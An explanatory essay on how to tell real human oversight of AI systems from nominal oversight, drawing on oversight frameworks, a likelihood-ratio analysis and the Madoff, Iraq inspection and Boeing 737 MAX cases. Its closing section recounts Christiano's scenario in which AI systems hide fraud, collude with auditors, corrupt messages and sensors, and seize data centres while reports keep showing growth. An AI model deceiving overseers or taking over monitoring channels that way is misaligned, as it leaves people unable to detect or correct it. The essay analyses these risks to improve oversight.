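# Telling real oversight of AI systems from the appearance of it

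## What separates real oversight from its appearance

Human oversight of an AI system means that at least one person supervises it, usually with the authority to change what it does. This is easy to set up on paper. In a warehouse, for example, software might decide what stock to order, where the robots put it and which deliveries leave first. Every Monday the same software sends the manager a report that summarises the week and makes a handful of proposals. The manager reads it and approves them all. When the company's owner asks why the stock of winter tyres has doubled, the manager repeats the report's paragraph about them. The manager can't answer when the owner asks what would happen if the tyre supplier went bankrupt, which the report doesn't mention.

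This manager may be exercising nominal oversight, which exists in form, as a sign-off, a report or a stop button, but would not detect or change bad conduct. It is hard to know from outside, because a manager who understood the warehouse thoroughly would also approve good proposals, and in most weeks the two managers' paperwork would be identical. The owner therefore needs to know what observable evidence would tell them apart.

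The principal is the person or body that an organisation or AI system acts for and that is formally entitled to direct it; here, that is the owner. The overseer is the person, team or other AI system that checks the system's conduct for the principal; here, that is the manager. The warehouse software is an AI agent, which Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), describe as a language model joined to an action layer. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece. The action layer carries out the model's plans using tools, files and outside services. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted in training and determine its output. Its chain of thought is the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts.

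### Being informed, comprehending and being able to intervene

Oversight covers three conditions, and a person can meet some without meeting the others. A person is informed if they receive true information about the system. They comprehend the system if they can use what they know to predict its behavior. They can intervene if something they do would change the outcome. A night-shift technician may know exactly which faults the robots have but lack the password to stop them, while the manager may have the password but not know when to use it. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done and when to pause it.

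More information does not necessarily improve understanding. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer this trivia question. Nothing in the log was secret, but checking the steps behind the answer would have meant reading a text as long as a research paper.

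Control needs its own definition because regulators and researchers often use the word interchangeably with oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) takes the distinction from research on company boards, where control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself. For AI systems, the paper defines control as measures that prevent failures before or during operation, such as a spending cap, a sealed test environment or a lock. Oversight in this sense happens afterwards, or at the level of policy, and serves to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid the next one. So oversight can prevent harm only when it is backed by control. In practice, control is the ability to stop, correct or replace a system in time and without more disruption than its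 operator could bear. If a company has dismissed everyone who knew how to run its warehouse by hand, it may be unable to use a working stop button, because stopping the system would also stop the warehouse.

A person's place in the procedure does very little to determine whether oversight is real. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a "gate", a person whose contribution the process needs to produce a decision, from a "switch", a person outside the process who can redirect it. If robots wait for a manager's signature, the manager is a gate. On their account, overseeing is the work of a switch, who must be prepared for the role and in a position to watch the operation consciously and step in where that would substantially reduce risk. Clicking "approve" every time without judging does not make someone an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*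 (2026) likewise holds that a gate which people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all".

Timing also matters, because the manager can stop a particular proposal on Monday only if the agent hasn't already carried it out. Otherwise, the manager can influence only the weeks that follow.

Baum and Laux also use a warehouse example, in which a safety operator watches a robot fleet through aggregate figures and camera feeds and intervenes when the operator's own assessment of the logistics calls for it. The manager in the first example has no such cameras. If the robots' software cannot tamper with the cameras, they form an independent channel, a source of information that the overseen party does not produce and cannot alter.

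Manheim and Homewood offer a rough measure of oversight that multiplies coverage (the share of cases someone reviews), detection (the share of faults in those cases that the reviewer finds) and remediation (the share of those findings that someone fixes). If the manager reviews every proposal but finds none of the faults in them, the score is zero, whatever the remediation rate. A colleague who examines one proposal in four, finds 80% of the faults in those and gets 90% of the findings fixed scores 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.18, even though the manager has more signatures in the log.

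### What an overseer needs

Passi and Singh, drawing on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, name four components of effective oversight. Knowledge is an adequate understanding of what the system can do, how it works and how it fails. Observation is being able to see and interpret what the system is doing, including its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its results. Control is the power to direct the system, for instance by limiting its tools and data or by forbidding certain actions. Intervention is stepping in on time to pause, redirect, roll back or shut down the system, and it depends on the other three. In the agent systems that Passi and Singh observed, the builders had mostly provided for intervention and sometimes for control, but had neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.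 Passi and Singh write that oversight "becomes nominal" where users have too little visibility or control.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, begin with the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk, and ask when a person can reliably serve it. Their answer is a strict "if and only if" with four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. A broken stop button is a "pseudo-option" and does not count, and neither does an objection in a workplace that ignores objections by default.
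- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the decision they face, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can remove this, and so can a job so dull that a normal mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. An overseer of a university admissions system who overrides its rankings out of racism may meet all the other conditions.

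On this account, moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A warehouse manager who could not have known that a proposal was dangerous was therefore not morally responsible for letting it through, even though they signed the form. Passi and Singh borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who are better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm.

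| What the overseer needs | Passi and Singh | Sterz and colleagues | The warehouse manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know the system and the situation | Knowledge, observation | Epistemic access | Has only the agent's own report |
| To be able to change the outcome | Control, intervention | Causal power | Can refuse a proposal, if refusals have any effect |
| To be in a fit state to act | No separate component | Self-control | Depends on the time and attention that Monday leaves |
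| To want to do the job | No separate component | Fitting intentions | Doubtful if a bonus depends on the number of parcels shipped |

The lists agree on the core requirement that an overseer know enough and be able to do enough. Passi and Singh divide each half more finely, which helps identify what a particular product lacks. Sterz and colleagues add the overseer's state and motives, which are harder to observe than a missing button. They also count an option as real even if it is unattractive, but their example is halting a production line for no reason. A justified stop that is too expensive to use falls somewhere between their categories, and a principal would be unwise to count it as control.

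The four conditions have since gained wider acceptance. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, names the same four. It is the official report of a meeting in summer 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, which brought together researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube, Langer and colleagues, published a fuller working definition from the seminar in May 2026. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates a need. Monitoring corresponds to the epistemic condition of Sterz and colleagues, and intervention to causal power.

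Unlike the two lists, the Dagstuhl definition measures success by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is surely the right goal, but it is hard to use as a test. A warehouse may have no accidents because the manager is watchful, because the agent is good, or by luck. The effect of oversight is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody normally sees the latter.

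Real oversight can also become nominal gradually. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use "calibration debt" to describe a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. People rely on the system a little more after each satisfactory week, and severe failures may be too rare to reverse the increase. The manager may have checked every proposal against the shelves in January and stopped by June, but still signed every form. Kasneci and Kasneci offer this as a perspective and do not estimate how common it is.

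### Comprehension, and how much of it is enough

One can define comprehension of a system as the ability to predict what it will do in new cases, explain why, and foresee the effects of changing it. Manheim and Homewood say an overseer must understand the system's inputs, outputs, components and their interactions, as well as how it responds to different classes of change, which is close to the third of these abilities. In the warehouse, the owner could ask which goods the agent will move to the front before a public holiday, why it prefers those goods, and what it would do if the company halved its overtime budget.

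Giving reasons is the easiest of these abilities to fake. The manager can copy a reason from the report, and it may even be correct. A prediction about a case the report does not cover is harder to copy, and next week's events will show whether it is right. Baum and Laux use a related test for a different purpose, to distinguish people who work alongside a system from people who think through it. They ask whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgment by independent means. The manager who only repeats the report could not have done so. That manager's judgment may still be right, but it is useless as a check on the agent because it will be wrong whenever the report is.

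One objection is that nobody fully understands a large organisation either. The head of a hospital cannot predict what each surgeon will do tomorrow, and no minister can explain every decision of a ministry. If overseers had to understand that much, all oversight of anything large would be oversight in name only, and there would be no point in distinguishing it from real oversight.

The objection is sound against a demand for complete understanding, but Sterz and colleagues do not demand that. They allow an overseer to be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as the overseer knows enough to achieve the relevant objectives. How much is enough depends on the context, so they deliberately leave the word "sufficient" vague in their definitions. The natural way to judge it is by the decisions the principal has to make. The owner of the warehouse must decide whether to keep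 the agent, whether to let it sign contracts with suppliers, and when to shut it down. For those decisions, the owner needs to know whether the agent hides losses, but not which route a single robot takes.

Heads of large organisations also have help that the manager does not. Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight can be distributed. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects single scans, a senior colleague audits the decisions, and a safety officer watches for drift in the software over time. Each person understands only a part, but they can contradict one another. Having several people would add little if they all depended on summaries by the same agent.

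Under a relative standard, a principal who wants to look like an overseer can declare very little to be enough. None of these definitions prevents this. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness suffices, and Baum and Laux observe that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". One can still specify the decisions first and then test whether the overseer knows enough to make them.

### Weighing the evidence: the likelihood ratio

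Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection: the overseer collects cues until they are strong enough to warrant stepping in. Anyone who judges the overseer faces a problem of the same form, and there the useful cues are those that real oversight and nominal oversight would not produce equally often. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if oversight is real, divided by its probability if oversight is nominal:

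LR = P(evidence | real) / P(evidence | nominal)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if oversight is real, divided by its probability if oversight is nominal. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that oversight is real by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence. A ratio above 1 favours real oversight, a ratio below 1 favours nominal oversight, and a ratio near 1 barely changes the odds.

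Suppose the owner starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, and learns that the manager approved every proposal last month. A nominal overseer would always do that. A real one might do it in 90% of months, since the agent's proposals are usually good. The ratio is 0.9 / 1 = 0.9, so the probability that oversight is real falls only slightly, from 50% to about 47%.

The owner then plants an error in the next batch, a proposal to store solvents beside the battery chargers, to see whether the manager catches it. Suppose a real overseer would catch it 80% of the time and a nominal one 5% of the time, by luck. If the manager catches it, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, and the probability of real oversight rises from 47% to about 94%. If the manager approves it, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21, and the probability falls to about 16%.

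These figures are invented, and real cases rarely come with any, but two points still apply. First, the ratio depends on the test as much as on the manager. If the planted proposal had contained a glaring misprint, a manager who merely skims would have caught it too, and the ratio would have been close to 1. Second, weak evidence can add up. If the months are independent, a real overseer would approve everything for a whole year with a probability of 0.9 to the twelfth power, about 0.28, so an unbroken year of approvals counts against the manager, but only if some of the proposals deserved refusal. If the agent made no mistakes all year, both kinds of manager would have approved everything and the ratio would be exactly 1.

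The same division applies to each kind of evidence discussed below: the histories of failed companies, the logs of AI systems in use, planted errors, shutdown drills, tests of explanations, audits and inspections. In each case, the question is how likely the result was if the oversight was real, and how likely it was if the oversight was hollow.

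## How oversight became hollow in human organisations, and what exposed it

Companies, regulators and treaty bodies struggled with oversight that existed only in name long before anyone supervised an AI agent. Economists and sociologists have explained how it can arise without anyone intending it, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of the worst failures in enough detail to show which check would have caught them.

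### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A principal with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but she will rarely want to if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

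In their model, a principal and an agent can carry out one of several projects or none. At first the projects look alike, and at least one is bad enough that nobody would pick blindly. The agent investigates, and with probability e he learns what every project is worth. Otherwise he learns nothing. The principal also investigates, and learns the same with probability E. If she knows the projects, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent knows them, she approves his proposal. If neither knows, they carry out no project.

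The agent therefore really decides with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose the principal learns about the projects in 5% of cases and the agent in 90%. The agent then decides in 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, of cases, and the principal in 5%. In the remaining 9.5%, neither knows enough to go ahead. The principal still has the last word on everything and signs every project that is approved.

Whether this harms her depends on how well the agent's preferences match hers. Aghion and Tirole call this congruence and write it as α, the share of her best possible profit B that she gets on average when the agent's favourite project goes ahead. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, she expects

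EB + (1 − E)eαB

If the agent held the right to decide, he would choose whenever he knew the projects, and her choice would count only when he did not. She would then expect

eαB + (1 − e)EB

The difference between the two is Ee(1 − α)B. So if both parties investigate as hard as before, the right to decide is worth something only when both know the projects and disagree. With E = 0.05 and e = 0.9, that right is worth at most 4.5% of B.

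| Congruence α | Learns in 5% of cases, keeps the right to decide | Learns in 5% of cases, gives the right away | Learns in 90% of cases, keeps the right to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 B | 0.905 B | 0.990 B |
| 0.5 | 0.478 B | 0.455 B | 0.945 B |
| 0.1 | 0.136 B | 0.095 B | 0.909 B |

When interests are perfectly aligned, an ignorant principal loses little, and it makes no difference who holds the right to decide. When α is 0.1, her ignorance costs her most of the profit, and keeping the right to decide recovers only about 4% of B, so what she knows matters far more than whether she holds that right.

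A principal's sensible choices can leave her ignorant. In the model, she investigates until further effort is no longer worthwhile, and the gain from that effort is proportional to (1 − αe)B. If α and e are both 0.5, that is 0.75B. If both are 0.9, it is 0.19B. She therefore has less reason to investigate when the agent is better and more trustworthy. Aghion and Tirole treat α as known, but a real principal has to estimate it, partly by investigating. If she overestimates α, she will investigate too little and so find little evidence of her mistake.

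Overload and urgency have the same effect. A superior with many subordinates learns less about each one, and a superior with a short deadline is more likely to approve a proposal after a quick look. Aghion and Tirole find that a well-designed firm keeps its managers somewhat overloaded, because subordinates investigate harder when they expect to be overruled less often. This finding does not justify neglecting fraud, because they distinguish their model from cases such as embezzlement, where both sides know beforehand what would count as misconduct and more checking improves conduct.

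Formal authority can still help an ignorant principal if she can demand proof. Aghion and Tirole call information "hard" if the other party can verify it instantly and at no cost, and "soft" if they have to take it on trust. Suppose one of the projects would lose the principal money. If the information is hard, she can refuse to approve any proposal until the agent shows that it isn't the losing one, but if it is soft, she has only his assurance.

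One way for an outsider to measure real authority, Aghion and Tirole suggest, is to count how often superiors overrule subordinates, with a correction for proposals that subordinates never made because they expected a refusal. In their model, an uncorrected count can mislead, because a principal who knows little may overrule the agent more often than one who knows a lot. In the simplest version, the principal overrules the agent with probability Ee(1 − α), where α is the chance that both prefer the same project. Take e = 0.9 again. A principal who learns about the projects in 90% of cases (E = 0.9), with an α of 0.98, overrules the agent 1.6% of the time. One who learns about them in only 5% of cases (E = 0.05), with an α of 0.5, does so 2.25% of the time.

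### Structures that stand apart from the work

Aghion and Tirole's principal would like to know more, if finding out took less effort. Other organisations have reasons to keep their formal controls away from the work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that many formal structures exist because society expects them. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, resources and better prospects of survival, whether or not they help it do its job. When these structures would interfere with daily work, the organisation "decouples" them from it and relies on confidence and good faith instead of inspection.

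A hospital might set up a safety committee because its insurers expect one, and then never send it a case that could embarrass a surgeon. This doesn't require anyone to lie, since the committee meets, keeps minutes and may believe that its work matters. But a hospital with effective oversight would also have a committee, so having one is almost no evidence that the oversight works.

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that as audits spread through business and public services, they came to focus more on an organisation's own systems of control and less on the work those systems were meant to control. An auditor may confirm that a company has a procedure for checking invoices, and that staff have signed the form each time, without looking at a single invoice. Companies learn to prepare for such audits by keeping their forms in order.

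These accounts describe general tendencies and don't estimate how often controls turn out to be empty. They do suggest asking whether a particular overseer ever sees the work through anything except the organisation's description of it. In each of the three cases below, the overseers mostly saw only that description.

### Madoff and the account nobody checked

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known stock-trading firm alongside an investment business that was a Ponzi scheme. He paid departing clients with other clients' money and sent out statements showing trades he had never made. The regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had the power to examine his books and question him under oath. After Madoff confessed in December 2008, the SEC's Inspector General investigated how the agency had missed the fraud. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) lists six substantive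 complaints since June 1992, which had led to three examinations and two investigations. The 2005 version of one complaint was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and gave about 30 warning signs.

SEC examiners saw mainly what Madoff showed them. In 2005 he told them that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, then "closer to 15". He was vague when they asked how he carried out his trades, and they accepted his account. These details come from the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), for which the consultancy FTI reviewed the examiners' work.

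The staff's beliefs shaped what they looked for. The examinations of 2004 and 2005 concentrated on front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of a client's order to profit from the price change. The investigation that followed the 2005 complaint dealt mostly with whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures. In each case the staff assumed that there were trades, so they could have answered all of these questions correctly without finding the fraud.

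The available check was to ask the Depository Trust Company, which records the securities each firm holds. FTI later did this for holdings of 14 large American stocks on 26 January 2005. The depository had 90,200 shares in the account of Madoff's firm. The paperwork Madoff had sent to a single client fund showed 35,682,300 shares of the same stocks, almost 400 times as many. FTI also compared another client's statements with the trades Madoff had reported to the market over several days in March 2005. For every stock and day examined, the client's supposed volume was between two and 12 times the firm's reported total.

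The check had limits. On some days, the first fund's whole portfolio was supposedly in US Treasury bills, which institutions abroad can also hold, so the examiners might not have been able to establish a total. FTI could not verify the options trades because its data were incomplete. FTI also knew it was looking at a fraud, which makes it easier to choose the right day and records. Still, the examiners had the client statements in their files and the authority to request the rest. Madoff's clients and their auditors normally had no access to the trading data.

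The SEC came close to exposing Madoff's scheme several times. In 1992 its staff looked at depository records, but they got them from Madoff. In December 2003 examiners drafted a letter asking the securities industry's own regulator for trading data, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the depository. The SEC never called the depository, although Madoff later said, according to the ABA Journal, that he had expected it to call the following Monday and the scheme to end.

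On two other occasions, the SEC received independent evidence but didn't recognise its significance. In 2005 a bank that Madoff claimed to use for clearing trades replied that his account showed no transactions for the period in question. The official who received the reply saw no need to follow it up, and the examiners under that official testified that they never saw it. Later the industry regulator told investigators that Madoff had held no options on a date they had asked about, and they didn't follow that up either.

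A senior examiner quoted by Insurance Journal (2009) explained that Madoff's own records proved nothing, because a person who steals clients' money will not hesitate to forge documents. Madoff produced orderly statements, as an honest adviser would have. According to Kotz, Madoff also told hesitant clients that the SEC had examined him, and some invested because of it. Several private firms with no legal power to compel answers looked at the same warning signs and did not invest.

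Kotz found no evidence that bribery, personal ties or pressure from senior officials had influenced the work. The staff were inexperienced, their supervisors had given them too narrow a task, and Madoff had an answer to every question. His confession finally exposed the scheme.

### Iraq and the buildings that were not on the list

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Thome (1992), a former member of the agency's inspection team, recalled that its knowledge of the country before 1991 came from twice-yearly visits to facilities at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre. Inspectors compared the nuclear material at these facilities with Iraq's declarations.

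Iraq was meanwhile running a secret weapons programme, much of it in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha itself. Baute (2004), who then ran the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* that the programme went undetected for a decade. Baute attributes this to a shared belief among governments that countries that had signed the treaty would keep their promises, and that inspectors therefore only needed to verify what each country declared. According to *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards*, a study of the lessons from Iraq, outsiders did suspect the programme but grossly underestimated it.

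However carefully the inspectors worked, they could not have shown whether a country was honest, because its declared buildings would pass even if it did secret work next door. Visiting the same buildings more often would not have helped much.

According to Baute, better checks were possible with a fuller declaration, access to undeclared buildings, the many open sources of the late 1980s and information from other governments. The agency also already had the right to carry out special inspections beyond the routine ones, but such a right can lapse in practice when nobody expects it to be used. When the agency's staff proposed reforms in October 1991, one of the first items was to reaffirm that right (Mayhew, 2023).

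Inspectors exposed the programme only after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and been defeated. In April 1991 the UN Security Council demanded that Iraq give inspectors unconditional access. Iraq hid equipment and cleaned up sites, but inspectors arrived unannounced, wiped surfaces and analysed the particles, and traced what Iraq had bought abroad during the 1980s. By Baute's account, they had uncovered the broad extent of the programme well before August 1995, when the official who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes left the country. Iraq then handed over large quantities of documents before he could reveal them. It also let inspectors talk to all the relevant staff, whereas it had previously tended to offer one spokesperson for each technical area.

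In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing inspection arrangements. It expanded what states must report and where inspectors may go. Inspectors went from checking whether the declared material was all there to checking whether the declaration was complete.

When inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, they had the right to go anywhere and a decade's worth of records. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme but needed more time to finish. A *Newsweek* article that the IAEA reprinted beside Baute's reported 247 inspections at 147 sites. After the invasion, an American-led survey group searched the country and found nothing to contradict the inspectors. Baute had an obvious interest in the agency's reputation, but the agency did not control the later search.

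So "we found nothing" was poor evidence in the 1980s but good evidence in 2003. Before 1991, inspectors would very probably have reported this whether or not Iraq had a hidden programme. By 2003, a hidden programme would have had to escape unannounced visits, particle sampling, interviews and checks on Iraq's imports. Weak oversight can cause false alarms as well as false reassurance. Iraq had no inspectors from the end of 1998 until late 2002. Satellite images and defectors' stories were a poor substitute, and Baute complains that people took the most pessimistic guesses at face value.

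### The 737 MAX and the test the regulator did not see

The Boeing 737 MAX is a less clear-cut case than Madoff and Iraq, who both set out to deceive. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approved the aircraft in March 2017, had handed part of its checking to Boeing, the company it was regulating. The aircraft's engines were larger than its predecessor's and in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

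On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading from this sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019 much the same happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people. This account follows the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote after receiving an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

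Much of the FAA's oversight of the aircraft went through "authorized representatives", Boeing employees whom it permits to check designs on its behalf. They answered to both Boeing and the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. They warned in their minutes that calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". One of the representatives agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that he or she told the FAA.

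In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a flight simulator and judged the condition catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew of this result. The committee found no evidence that any of them passed it on, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

Regulators and airlines therefore believed that MCAS was a minor extension of something familiar, and that a trained crew would deal with any malfunction. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classed it as safety-critical. MCAS worked by moving the stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the aircraft's nose up or down. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let it move the stabiliser further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA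 officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

Boeing already had the result of the most telling check in its files. The FAA could also have put its own pilots in a simulator, failed the sensor without warning them and timed their response, a test that didn't depend on what Boeing called the system. In 2015 one of the authorized representatives had already asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation. Boeing did not resolve these concerns, and the FAA did not hear of the ones raised in 2016.

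An omission also played a part in the first crash. On the aircraft's previous flight, MCAS had also activated wrongly, and an off-duty pilot in the spare seat told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next morning's crew fought more than 20 activations without that information.

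The certification process did not expose the design. FAA officials learned of the redesign after the first crash. The agency grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

Better information alone would not have fixed the FAA's oversight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also describes FAA managers who overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, in one instance over lightning protection on a different aircraft. Those experts lacked the power to act on what they knew. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee's staff reply that if a compliant aircraft model can crash twice in five months, the rules are at fault. The staff were partisan, but the inference doesn't depend on their politics. Compliance is weak evidence of safety if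 the rules let a manufacturer withhold its most alarming test result.

### Independent confirmation and the search for omissions

The likelihood ratio from the warehouse example also applies to evidence about the party being overseen. Suppose a regulator has ten reassuring documents about a company. An honest company would produce each one with probability 0.9 and a dishonest company with probability 0.45, so each has a ratio of 2. If the documents came from ten sources that err independently, the ratios would multiply to 2^10, or 1,024, which is very strong evidence of honesty. If one manager wrote all ten and made them agree, the last nine would add nothing and the total would still be 2. If a dishonest manager could forge them well, the total would be close to 1, because a dishonest company would be almost as likely as an honest one to produce them.

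An overseer can therefore learn more from one phone call to an independent source than from a thick file supplied by the party it oversees. Madoff could write any number of statements, but he could not put shares into the depository's records. To judge whether a channel is independent, one has to trace it from the event to the overseer and check whether the overseen party could change anything along the way. In 1992 the depository was independent of Madoff, but the SEC got its copies of the records from him, so he could have altered them.

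The authorized representatives at Boeing had a similar weakness. The FAA would hear nothing if a representative found no problem, or if they found one but feared the consequences of reporting it. Silence could have been evidence that nothing was wrong only if representatives had been able to report problems safely.

Independent confirmation tests whether a statement is true, not whether it is complete. An inspector who samples only from a list supplied by the inspected party can never find what the list leaves out, however large the sample. An inspector who visits every declared building seems to have 100% coverage, but if half the relevant work is deliberately hidden elsewhere, the true coverage by Manheim and Homewood's measure of oversight is 50%.

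Finding omissions calls for other methods. The inspectors in Iraq looked for things a hidden programme would almost certainly need, such as imported equipment, and for traces it would almost certainly leave, such as particles on a wall. They turned up at places and times Iraq had not chosen, and they wanted to talk to the people who did the work. Five of the six complaints about Madoff came from outsiders, and the sixth came from emails inside another firm. The earliest warnings about MCAS came from engineers and pilots inside Boeing.

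The warehouse owner could do much the same on a small scale. The owner could compare the agent's stock report with the suppliers' invoices to test whether it is accurate, and walk down an aisle the report never mentions to test whether it is complete. These tests mean little if the agent can rewrite the invoices or know in advance which aisle the owner will pick.

Such checks cost money and disturb honest people. SEC examiners may have avoided contacting Madoff's clients in 2004 for fear of disrupting his business, and one team thought it might be legally liable if it did. These worries are understandable, since regulators examine many firms and most of them are not Ponzi schemes. FTI recommended a limited duty, under which examiners would verify a sample of trades or balances with third parties whenever an examination involves specific allegations of fraud. A sample would have been enough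 to catch Madoff, whose figures were wrong by a factor of hundreds, but it would be much less likely to catch someone who faked one trade in a thousand.

### What failures can and cannot teach

All three cases are famous because oversight failed, so they are a poor guide to how often it fails. An inquiry into Madoff counts the complaints that proved right but not the complaints about honest firms that the same staff rightly set aside, so it can't show how well the staff told them apart. The cases also don't show that taking someone's word usually ends badly. If most advisers are honest, an examiner who trusts them all will be right most of the time, and Aghion and Tirole's model explains why that can even be a reasonable policy. But until a dishonest adviser comes along, that examiner's record looks just as good as the record of one who checks.

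Hindsight also makes the decisive check look more obvious than it was. An examiner in 2005 had limited time and many possible questions to ask. The fairest comparison is with people who had the same facts beforehand, and the SEC did worse than private investors, who reached the right conclusion with fewer powers. The 2003 inspections in Iraq are also useful evidence because the inspectors reached a correct conclusion before anyone knew the answer. But that is one success, and it relied on access that a defeated country had to accept, whereas AI developers largely choose what outside inspectors may see.

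The overseen parties were also people, who sometimes reveal what they are meant to hide. Madoff confessed, the supervisor of Iraq's weapons programmes left the country and a whistleblower gave the committee Boeing's survey. Deceiving an overseer took effort, and banks, suppliers and colleagues kept records that the deceivers did not control. An AI system that runs most of an organisation might write many of those records itself, and it would have no colleagues who might resign and talk. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which even the sensors people rely on show them only what they hope to see.

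## Arguments that advanced AI could make the two indistinguishable

In the Madoff and Iraq cases, a true record survived beyond the deceiver's reach. Several researchers argue that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. People would keep reading favorable reports, holding audits and guarding the stop button after they had stopped learning anything from doing so. Nobody has observed this. The case for it starts with a scenario and an argument about incentives, both of which rest on a machine learning problem that researchers have defined precisely.

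### A boom with no bad news

In a scenario Christiano published in 2021, AI systems begin by running factories, warehouses and shipping. They write code, design robots, and invest money based on forecasts and audits from other AI systems. At this stage, people can still follow what is going on.

Then the designs become so complicated that an engineer who looks at the plan for a new factory can no longer tell what its robots would do, or why this plan is better than another. People therefore start judging results instead of designs. Investors check that their balances go up, and generals check that the cities survive in war games.

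Some of the results turn out to be fraudulent. An AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent fourth quarter without any real revenue. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the messages coming out of it to make everything look fine.

People respond sensibly to the frauds they discover. They correct the figures and penalise the system responsible, and later systems learn to avoid anything that people would eventually recognise as fraud. People also install many more cameras, compare the footage with satellite images, and audit the auditors.

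Meanwhile, machines also take over the checking, building the sensors, communication links and bookkeeping systems. Chief executives mostly decide what to delegate, and rely on AI assistants for talking points that make them sound as if they understand their companies. Eventually, the only way to find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons is to ask another AI system. Investigators who take the factory apart find masses of robots and components whose purpose they can't work out. Finally, machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres, and stop or kill anyone who would intervene, while the reports continue to show good results.

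| Stage | What people can still do | What the reports show |
|---|---|---|
| People judge designs | Predict what a factory will do and say why | Growth |
| People judge results | Recognise a good result, and some frauds afterwards | Growth, with occasional scandals |
| People add sensors and audits | Catch the kinds of fraud they have seen before | Growth, with fewer scandals |
| AI systems build the sensors and audits | Ask an AI system | Growth, with hardly any scandals |
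| Machines seize the sensors | Nothing | Growth, with no scandals |

People stop understanding the factories at the second stage, when they no longer judge the designs, but the reports don't change at that point. A factory that shipped 10,000 widgets in the week before the engineers stopped trying to judge its plans can ship 10,000 the week after, and its accounts will look the same. The reports later improve, because each reform removes a kind of scandal that people know how to find.

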